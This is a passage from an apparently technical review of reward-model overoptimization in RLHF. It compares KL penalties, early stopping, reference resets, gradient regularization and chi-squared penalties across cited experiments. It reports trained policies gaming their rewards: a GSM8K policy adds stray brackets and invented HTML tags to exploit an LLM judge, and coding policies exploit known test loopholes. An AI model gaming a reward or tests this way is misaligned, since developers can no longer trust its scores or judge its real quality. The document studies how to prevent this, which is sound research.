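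The best β also depends on how long the runs last. In the same example, it is zero if every run ends at t = 1.5, about 0.48 if they end at t = 3, and 0.63 if they continue indefinitely. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of run length, a developer has to compare the best checkpoint from each run or plot gold reward against KL throughout training.

### Stopping every run early

Ackermann and colleagues compared early-stopped runs on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with a variant of GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Runs could last up to 500 or 1,000 steps, and they stopped each one early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled the preference pairs for the reward model and compared the trained policies' answers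 with reference answers to judge them.

| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without a penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added 4 to 9 points even though the unpenalized runs also used early stopping. If the gold curves had overlapped, as they did for Gao and colleagues, runs with and without the penalty should have scored the same. The stopping rule also used a win rate instead of the proxy reward, which made it more informative than most developers could afford.

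Some of the gain may not carry over to other judges, because the same judge was used to choose the stopping point and to evaluate the results. The penalized runs also had an advantage because the team tried several values of β, five for the two smaller models and two for the largest, and reported the best. The unpenalized runs had no equivalent setting to tune. When the team repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, with a new starting model and reward model each time, the penalized runs won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons. That spread is wider than the gap between penalty and no penalty. Still, the penalized runs did better at all three model sizes, which is fair evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping.

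### Why resets beat a weaker penalty

Reference resets give stronger evidence that the path the policy takes during training affects the result. If a reset only weakened the penalty, as the algebra suggests for rounds trained to convergence, lowering β would work just as well.

The test used TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying both the preference labels and the gold scores. For Pythia 1B, the team searched β between 0.03 and 0.08 with the ordinary penalty, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when resetting the reference every 200 steps. Resets raised that model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% and beat every constant β on the KL–gold frontier. The win rate also rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 0.5B, but Qwen 1.5B did not benefit, finishing at 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

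Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference model and lowering β on a schedule, to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on. If each round converged, this would reach the same optimum at every stage as resetting the reference model. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. They attribute the gap to resets holding the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does not do.

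In the Pythia 1B run, the reward climbed quickly just after a reset, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) jumped. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the reward model's error on the policy's current answers and the sharpness, which the team measured as the largest loss of reward among 32 small random changes to the policy's weights. These measurements suggest that the next round began with a reward model that was more accurate on the policy's answers, even though nobody had retrained it. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use routinely.

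Early stopping would cut out this settling period. A penalty lets the policy stay near one place after the reward stops rising. If this settling improves accuracy, that would explain how a penalized run can beat a stopped one. The experiment supports this explanation for resets, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the AlpacaFarm gains.

### Regularizing the gradient directly

The argument for flat maxima is that a policy at one exposes fewer errors in the proxy reward. A maximum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward. Under some assumptions, the proxy reward then also changes little between the policy's similar answers. If true quality varies smoothly, a large difference in proxy reward between two similar answers must be an error.

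The last step comes with an inequality. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most m, but their proxy rewards differ by more than g, where g is larger than m. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy form such a pair. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2P (S(g) − S(m))²,

where S is the logistic function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With m = 0.5, g = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Making such pairs rarer lowers this floor.

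Gradient regularization encourages flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the training objective. To estimate the correction, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how fast the slope is changing, and the update moves the weights away from regions where it changes fast. In the team's mathematics runs, this raised policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

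On AlpacaFarm, the method did better than the KL penalty at every size, and in all three repetitions of the 1.5B pipeline, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. In the third repetition, resets did even better, with 42.4% against the method's 40.2%. The method's strength also has to be tuned, and its runs used a higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶), chosen after a search for each method.

The theoretical case for gradient regularization is weaker than the experimental one. The theory assumes a policy with continuous, normally distributed actions, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover flat maxima where the reward model is wrong. For example, a reward model that consistently but mildly favors long answers might have no sharp peak for the method to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could encourage reward hacking in such a case, though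 they did not observe this.

### How the reward changes the penalty's value

The same KL penalty can hurt training with one reward and keep it from failing with another. The clearest example comes from Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One used a rule to check the final answer. The other used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was given the correct solution, to score the answer from 1 to 5. Both also rewarded correct formatting.

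| Test accuracy on GSM8K | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 8 points. That model had to change a great deal to go from 3% to above 50%, and the penalty discouraged that change. The 1.5B model started much closer to its final accuracy and lost only half a point. With the judge as the reward, training without the penalty ruined the 1.5B model. In the corresponding 0.5B runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early while the judge's score rose sharply.

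The difference between 1.9% and 55.5% overstates the penalty's advantage over early stopping, because both figures were measured after training. The untrained 1.5B model scored 37.5%, so a developer could get that score by discarding the failed run, and an early checkpoint may have done better. The comparison also used only one value of β, 0.05, carried over from the earlier experiments without tuning. A smaller value might have lowered the 0.5B model's score less under the rule. The 0.5B figures average three runs, but each 1.5B figure comes from a single run.

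A policy can still overoptimize a rule-based reward. On GSM8K, the formatting terms were worth up to 3 points in total and a correct answer only 2, and the unregularized 0.5B policy earned more formatting points but solved fewer problems than the policy with gradient regularization. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the team grouped questions by the starting model's accuracy. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group continued to improve slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group kept rising, to 16.2%. The MATH experiment had no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the drop.

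### A tuned penalty that did not hold

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 for each of two small policies. On TL;DR, 0.01 worked best for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The two policies had different reward models and run lengths (2,000 steps for Pythia and 500 for Qwen), so their best values of β need not agree. They did not sweep β for larger models.

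Even with the winning value, Pythia 1B's win rate fell from 55.8% at its best checkpoint to 21.0% at the end of the run. It had started at 15.7%. Gold reward began to fall at a KL of around 100 nats, and the penalty was too weak to stop the policy there. Keeping the best checkpoint would have preserved about 35 percentage points, but finding it that precisely required the gold model.

A coarse search for β, a weak reward model or both could explain the collapse in the run by Ono and colleagues. Their search jumped from 0.01 to 0.1, so it may have missed a better value in between. Ackermann and colleagues searched within that gap for the same policy, task and gold model, and reached 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. They also trained their reward model on more than twice as many preference pairs, about 278,000 against 116,000. When Ono and colleagues used five times their original preference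 data and tuned β again, their run ended at 63.3%.

Their AlpacaFarm runs, which used a penalty but no early stopping, went worse. Both policies ended below their starting models, with Qwen 1.5B falling from 37.8% to 26.9% and Qwen 3B from 47.9% to 42.3%. In the AlpacaFarm experiments described earlier, which also used early stopping, every penalized policy finished above its starting model. The two sets of experiments used different judges and training data, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on β alone to keep a policy from ending worse than it started.

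Proxy accuracy tracked these outcomes on TL;DR. The team sampled pairs of answers from the policy during training and checked how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. For Pythia 1B with the tuned penalty, agreement averaged 52.9%, barely better than guessing. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, but the reward model was still nearly useless for comparing its answers. For Qwen 1.5B, agreement averaged 65.8%, and the policy's win rate rose from 27.3% to 66.9%.

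### Trusting some rewards more than others

Ono and colleagues' remedy concerns the direction of each update. If the reward model scores an answer on the wrong side of the group's average, the answer's advantage has the wrong sign, and training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

Some signs are easier to flip than others. The reward model's last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector h, its internal representation of the answer. If the weights change by a vector of length L, the advantage A can change by at most L times the distance between h and the group's average vector h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

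Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold taken from the distribution of Δ in the current batch. Answers with a large Δ keep nearly their full advantage, while a Δ below ε makes the multiplier negative and reverses the answer's update.

With this change, Pythia 1B ended at 60.0%, close to its best checkpoint of 62.1% and above the 55.8% that perfect early stopping would have achieved on the standard run. Gemma 3, an independent judge from another model family, also rated this method above the others tested. But on TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, it ended at 66.0%, about the same as the standard method, while a competing method, which discourages answers the starting model would rarely give, reached 78.3%.

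Sign weighting did not remove the need for a KL penalty. Gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without sign weighting, but the weighted runs did better at β = 0.005 and 0.01. A more accurate proxy did not always give better results either. When the team trained the Pythia reward model on 2.3 million pairs, the threshold with the highest proxy accuracy, 69.2%, gave the lowest win rate, 43.0%. The standard method had a 64.1% win rate with a proxy accuracy of 59.8%. They attribute the poor results at that data size to an overfitted reward model. Caution also has a drawback, since a policy can keep its reward model accurate by exploring very little.

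In an older approach, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. In their PPO runs, with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong, either rule combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented overoptimization without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required β = 0.2, which significantly reduced final performance.

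This was evidence that a small penalty can suffice when something else limits the reward model's errors, but the ensemble result has not held in every setting. Ono and colleagues tested the variance rule with three reward models on TL;DR, and Pythia 1B ended at 6.1%, below its starting point. Larger reward models did not help. An ensemble can detect only disagreement among its members, so it cannot protect against an error they all share.

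### Errors too extreme for KL to limit

All these experiments treat KL as an imperfect limit on the damage a bad reward model can do. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under one condition KL doesn't limit this damage, because a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero while its answers are no better than the reference model's.

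The condition is that the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed. With a power law, extreme rewards are rare, but a policy can still make them more likely without incurring a large KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer with a proxy reward above x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. Its average reward is 1.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand doubles the average to about 3, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the reference model. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to one in ten thousand instead increases the average by about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. Raising the threshold further can make the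 gain as large and the KL as small as we like. If the extreme rewards are all errors, true quality barely changes, since the policy still behaves like the reference model at least 99.9% of the time.

No value of β fixes this. The formula for the penalized optimum holds only if the average of exp(r/β) is finite. Under a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every β, so there is no finite optimum.

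The proof applies to language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. It doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. However, it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training on the standard objective would more likely increase both reward and KL, which might still improve true quality. They worry more about runs that cap KL or adjust β to hold KL at a target.

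Finite sampling also offers some protection. RL reinforces answers that the policy has produced, and an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model would almost never be sampled from it. Stopping early leaves less time to find such an answer and make it common. Early stopping could therefore work where a KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, although this follows from how policy gradients work, not from the theorem.

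Current evidence suggests that reward models don't have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the rewards looked approximately normal. The scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so there may be others that raise the reward more with less divergence. A finite set of possible texts cannot strictly have a heavy-tailed reward, but the reward can follow a power law over a wide enough range to cause the same problem.

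Capping the reward rules out the catastrophe, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But the cap can create another error if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Why light tails are not enough

A companion theorem gives the opposite result when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. The true quality of the penalized optimum then grows without bound as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty would never cause overoptimization.

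This did not happen in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails, because answers with large errors tend to be bad, like the exploit in the three-answer example. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Even unbiased errors in the proxy reward can cause problems. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for answers more than one standard deviation from average quality. For the rest, it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4, so the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers with very high proxy rewards, average quality returns to zero, the average for all answers, because ordinary answers with a large positive error far outnumber exceptional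 ones.

A developer therefore can't tell from the shape of the reward distribution whether a KL penalty will work. The shape can show a risk of extreme errors, but the usual rise and fall of gold reward depends on which answers the reward model overrates.

### Penalizing the probability ratio

KL can stay small under extreme shifts because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, π/π₀. An answer made a million times more likely adds only twice as much to KL each time it is sampled as one made a thousand times more likely. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself and is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's answers, though some authors halve it. The two shifts in the power-law example have KL divergences of 0.013 and 0.003 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 1,000 and 10 billion.

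Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the ratio π/π₀ is also the right measure of the reward model's uncertainty. If the preference data came from the reference model, an answer that the trained policy gives a thousand times more often than the reference model is a thousand times rarer in the data than in the policy's output. The average of π/π₀ over the policy's own answers therefore measures how poorly the data cover that policy.

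If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can raise an answer's probability by a factor of about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient limits this factor to 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are about 22,000 and 11.

Their algorithm, χPO, applies this to DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. For any comparison policy, χPO's shortfall in true reward is at most of order

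√(C/n),

where n is the number of preference pairs and C is the average probability ratio for that comparison policy. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. The important point is that C depends only on the policy we want to match. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, which is why it can be drawn toward answers about which the data say almost nothing.

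The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which reward differences determine the probability of each choice. It also assumes that the language model can represent the regularized optimum and that its implied rewards are bounded. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. The best β depends on quantities unknown in advance, so Huang and colleagues have no data-driven way to choose it. A default based on the amount of data avoids that problem but gives a weaker guarantee.

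### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also arrives at chi-squared divergence, but by a different argument that doesn't require independent errors or light tails. It assumes that proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, with correlation ρ, under the reference policy. It defines a policy as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves the policy's true reward below the reference policy's.

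The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can shift the average of that error by at most √χ². Subtracting the worst case from the gain in proxy reward gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²) / ρ.

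A developer could maximize the right-hand side. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the penalty strength then depends on the correlation. In the proxy's original units, it is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so the penalty is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and grows as the correlation weakens.

In the three-answer example, the correlation under the reference model is 0.81. At t = 2, the formula guarantees a gain in gold reward of at least 0.18, and the actual gain is 0.19. At t = 3, the penalty exceeds the proxy gain, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain, and by then the policy is worse than the reference model. The guaranteed gain is largest at about t = 1.7, close to the true peak at 1.58. KL and proxy reward could not have located that peak without the correlation.

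The guarantee is rarely this tight, because the worst possible error may be far from the actual one. *Correlated Proxies* used several reward-hacking benchmark environments to test penalties on a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In every environment, these penalties gave higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities alone. A chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than a KL penalty to the choice of coefficient, and often gave higher true reward.

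For a language model, a developer could estimate the correlation before training by asking people to rate a sample of the reference model's answers. The chi-squared term would be harder to measure because its value can depend mostly on a few answers whose probabilities have grown enormously, and a modest sample of the policy's answers may contain none of them.

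## How do the learning rate and the length of training matter?

In the idealized run, only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters. In a real run, each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient and can overshoot. Increasing either the learning rate or the number of steps moves the policy farther, but only a larger learning rate also makes training noisier and less stable.

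### Separating distance from noise

Suppose each estimated gradient equals the true gradient g plus an independent error with average squared length σ², and g changes little over n steps. At learning rate η, with t = ηn, the weights end up at an average squared distance from their starting point of

t²‖g‖² + ηtσ².

The squared distance moved along the gradient, η²t²‖g‖², depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the number of steps t. The squared distance due to noise, η²tσ², depends on that product and also on the learning rate. A run with a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many steps therefore moves just as far along the gradient, but its squared distance due to noise is a quarter as large.

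For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so noise also adds KL, usually without adding reward. If noise accounts for 1 nat of a 5-nat run and a slower run cuts that to 0.25 nats, the slower run would earn about the same reward at 4.25 nats.

Training becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds a threshold. Near an optimum with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. With h = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves the distance at every step, but a rate of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the policy overshoots by more each time. A small enough learning rate never causes this growing overshoot, however many steps are taken. Adam, the usual optimizer for RLHF, rescales each update, which moves the threshold but does not remove it.

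Comparing learning rates after the same number of steps mixes these effects. If the faster run gives worse answers, it may only have gone farther past the same peak. A fairer test continues the slower run until its KL matches, then compares gold rewards. If the two gold curves overlap when plotted against KL, the learning rate changed only how fast the run moved along the curve. If the faster run's curve is lower, noise or instability reduced its gold reward. The test needs several random seeds per rate, because noise also makes runs at the same rate differ. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners already compare KL across runs, partly because a very large value can point to a bug.

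### InstructGPT's scans

In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged learning rates by human ratings, which few later studies have done. They tried rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for policies of 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, using both plain PPO and PPO-ptx, which adds gradients from pretraining text to each update.

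With plain PPO, every run diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, the middle of the tested range on a logarithmic scale. Results with PPO-ptx were less sensitive to the learning rate, possibly because Adam scales each update by the recent size of the whole gradient, so a large pretraining gradient leaves the reward with a smaller share of each step. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, the team had the resources to try only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶, which is too few to locate the best one.

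The scans show which learning rates worked, but they plot human ratings against learning rate rather than KL. So for the runs that did not diverge, we can't tell whether a lower rating came from noise or from overoptimization.

The standard run lasted 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one sampled answer. It used about 31,000 different prompts, each roughly eight times. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx policy for longer did not help, and doubling the length of the run reduced benchmark performance somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues left open whether larger models or more prompts would change this. The learning rate was constant after a short warmup, so a lower or decaying rate might also have made a longer run worthwhile.

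"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared batch sizes of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on the same model, and people rated the results for 512 highest. Each batch was split into minibatches, with one update per minibatch. Minibatch sizes from 8 to 64 were tested, and 32 did slightly better than 64, but the paper's final models used 64 because it made better use of the hardware.

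The minibatch test is partly a second test of the learning rate. Halving the minibatch from 64 to 32 doubles the number of updates in a standard run, from 4,000 to 8,000, and doubles σ². Together, these changes quadruple both the progress and the wandering in the formula above, as doubling the learning rate would. If the team kept the rate fixed, the small difference in results between minibatches of 32 and 64 fits the low sensitivity to learning rate they saw with PPO-ptx.

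They also used a moving average of the policy's weights, with a decay of 0.992, which covers roughly the last 125 versions. Averaging cancels part of the noise while keeping most of the distance the weights have moved, so it offers some of the benefit of a lower learning rate without the longer training run that a lower rate requires.

### Few studies measure quality and drift together

Controlled studies that vary the learning rate and report both true quality and KL are still rare. The closest recent example is *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), in which Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on TL;DR and had GPT-4o mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. They mainly tested whether an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, could replace the KL penalty.

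| Policy size | KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ | No KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ | No KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |

The entropy bonus did not explain the stable runs, since the 1B policy did about as well without it at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The 2.8B policy overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

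In the idealized model, a KL penalty makes the learning rate matter less because the policy slows as it nears a resting point. With β = 0.5, that point is s = 2, where s measures the policy's progress. Doubling the learning rate raises t from 4 to 8 but moves s only from 1.73 to 1.96. Without a penalty, the same change doubles s from 4 to 8.

However, the results do not separate the effect of how far training moves the model from the effect of noise in the updates. Every run lasted about one pass through the data, so a run at 10⁻⁷ had only a tenth of the summed learning rate of a run at 10⁻⁶. The stable 1B run may have covered only the early part of the path that the faster run took. Ten passes at the lower rate would have tested this.

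Çağatan and Akgün tightened PPO's clipping range for the 2.8B policy from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, and the policy still overoptimized, which suggests that large individual steps were not the whole problem. It also collapsed at KL values similar to those at which the other two policies were stable, so a KL budget that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. The researchers ran each setting only once and caution that the odd pattern across sizes could be chance.

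Results can vary a lot between runs with identical settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 RL runs on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. They recorded the step at which at least half of a policy's sampled answers exploited a loophole. Changing only the learning rate shifted that step a lot, but so did repeating the same run. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%. A researcher who compares learning rates using one run each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the learning rate.

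Their simulator, fitted to a few reference runs, also predicted how the onset would shift at learning rates not used in the fit. We would expect this if the learning rate mostly changed the speed of training over the range they tested, though they measured onset in steps rather than KL.

A comparison within a fixed KL range is available for the proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues listed the highest reward gain each of their runs reached within a set KL range, which was 9.14 nats for the safety task. Three pairs of PPO runs on that task differed only in learning rate:

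| KL coefficient β | Reward gain at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Reward gain at 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.54 | 1.81 |

The lower learning rate gave higher reward in two of the three comparisons and lower reward in the third. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings differed by about 0.2, so only the gap at β = 0.05 looks clearly larger than chance. That gap is consistent with noisy or unstable training, since the run with the higher learning rate got much less reward from the same KL allowance. These gains are in proxy reward, not gold reward.

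Other studies report only the training objective, so a learning rate that does well in them could still lead to overoptimization. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, varied the learning rate for PPO and a new algorithm on summarization and dialogue. It found that 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the default in the open-source library TRL, was a good choice for both. That default is well above the rate at which InstructGPT's plain PPO runs diverged, so a learning rate from one project is a poor guide for another.

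Learning rates do not transfer between optimizers either. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained models on mathematics with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with Muon, a newer optimizer that processes each weight matrix as a whole. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally moved the policy farther from its starting point. Muon worked best at rates two to four times as high, and the two reached similar accuracy at their best rates. Forgetting tracked KL more closely than the learning rate or the distance the weights had moved, which supports comparing runs by KL. The reward was whether the answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't test overoptimization of a learned reward.

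### How much harm extra steps do

Doubling the length of a training run can do almost no harm. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, using a reward that compared the charts' structure. It extended training to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and had GPT-4o score the results separately. The reward and GPT-4o's score rose together, and after step 1,500 GPT-4o's score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5, so the main drawback of the extra steps was the added computing time.

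Longer training can also hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks when the reward is correct but the training tasks are too narrow. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents on simulated computer-security tasks for 1,000 steps with four versions of the reward, and tested them on unfamiliar tasks every 100 steps. For every version, success on the unfamiliar tasks peaked at 87% to 90% and then fell, while success on the training tasks stayed high. It fell from 90% to 75% with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, but only from 90% to 87% with a penalty for cost, a drop within the sampling error of 100 test runs. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting to the training scenarios.

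### Overtraining with a correct reward

Long training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve, even when the reward is correct and average accuracy holds steady. Chen, Zheng and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), using RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a rule checks each final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 140 steps, or roughly 20 epochs, with eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty.

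They compared Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is. They call a fall in Pass@256 during training diversity collapse. These are the averages for two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath:

| Point in training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

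The first five epochs raised Pass@1 by nearly 11 points and lowered Pass@256 by 4.5 points. The remaining 15 epochs raised Pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered Pass@256 by another 4.6. Success on the training problems kept rising during those later epochs, from 69% to 77%, so someone watching the training curve would have seen no reason to stop.

Diversity was therefore already falling before accuracy leveled off. Counting epochs understates how much of the training happened early, because the learning rate declined along a cosine curve. If it ended near zero, the first five epochs contained about 48% of the summed learning rate, and they accounted for about half of the total fall in Pass@256. Three measurements are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that diversity fell steadily as the model moved away from its starting point, rather than collapsing late in the run.

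A small drop in the chance of solving a rarely solved problem can cause a large drop in Pass@256. If the chance of solving a problem is p, then Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% lowers Pass@1 by less than a point but lowers Pass@256 from 92% to 23%. A problem that the policy solves one time in eight already has a Pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it can make success more reliable but can't noticeably raise its Pass@256.

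But such training can remove other problems from that set. Suppose the policy has two correct methods for a problem, one common and one rare. Ordinary gradients strengthen the common method faster, and eight samples may not include the rare one. Accuracy on that problem still improves, but because the parameters are shared, the policy can also come to prefer the common method on problems where only the rare one works.

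This loss is closer to an alignment tax, meaning abilities that a model loses through alignment training, than to overoptimization, because it affects something the reward never measured. A better reward model would help prevent the exploitation of a wrong reward, but here the high-scoring answers are correct, and a perfect checker would reward them in the same way. The loss is also harder to notice, because a developer who checks one answer per problem will see no decline.

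Chen and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the loss, starting from a training method that weights correct answers at 0.3 times the usual amount. Each entry shows Pass@1, then Pass@256.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| Stopped after 10 epochs | 37.3% / 74.9% | 37.6% / 78.3% |
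| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| Skipping problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

Stopping training early, at epoch 5, recovered 3.7 and 1.5 points of Pass@256 on the two benchmarks but lowered Pass@1 by 2.2 and 2.9 points.

The team's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, did better by choosing which problems to train on. For each problem, it uses the number of correct answers among the eight samples to estimate how much a higher success rate would raise Pass@16. It gives the most weight to problems with no correct answers and no weight to those with four or more. Pass@256 ended at or slightly above the starting model's level on both benchmarks, while Pass@1 stayed within two points of the full 20-epoch run.

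All these results come from one training set and a single run per method, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable. The team left out the KL penalty because earlier work found that it can hurt when the reward is exact. No one has tested in this setting whether a small penalty would have preserved the rare solutions, or how much accuracy would have dropped.

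## What does mixing in pretraining data preserve, and at what cost?

Training on a reward can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model behind InstructGPT, scored 69.8 on the reading test SQuADv2 before alignment and 52.0 after RLHF with plain PPO. One remedy is to keep training on the kind of text that produced the ability. PPO-ptx does this by adding a term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. The term is the pretraining coefficient γ times the average log-probability that the policy gives to pretraining text.

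### One PPO-ptx update

For each minibatch of 64 scored answers, the program that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the final InstructGPT models

1. computes the PPO gradient from the 64 answers, their rewards and the KL penalty;
2. draws 512 texts at random from GPT-3's pretraining data and computes the gradient of their log-probability;
3. multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ, which they set to 27.8, and adds it to the PPO gradient;
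4. passes the sum to the Adam optimizer, which updates the weights once.

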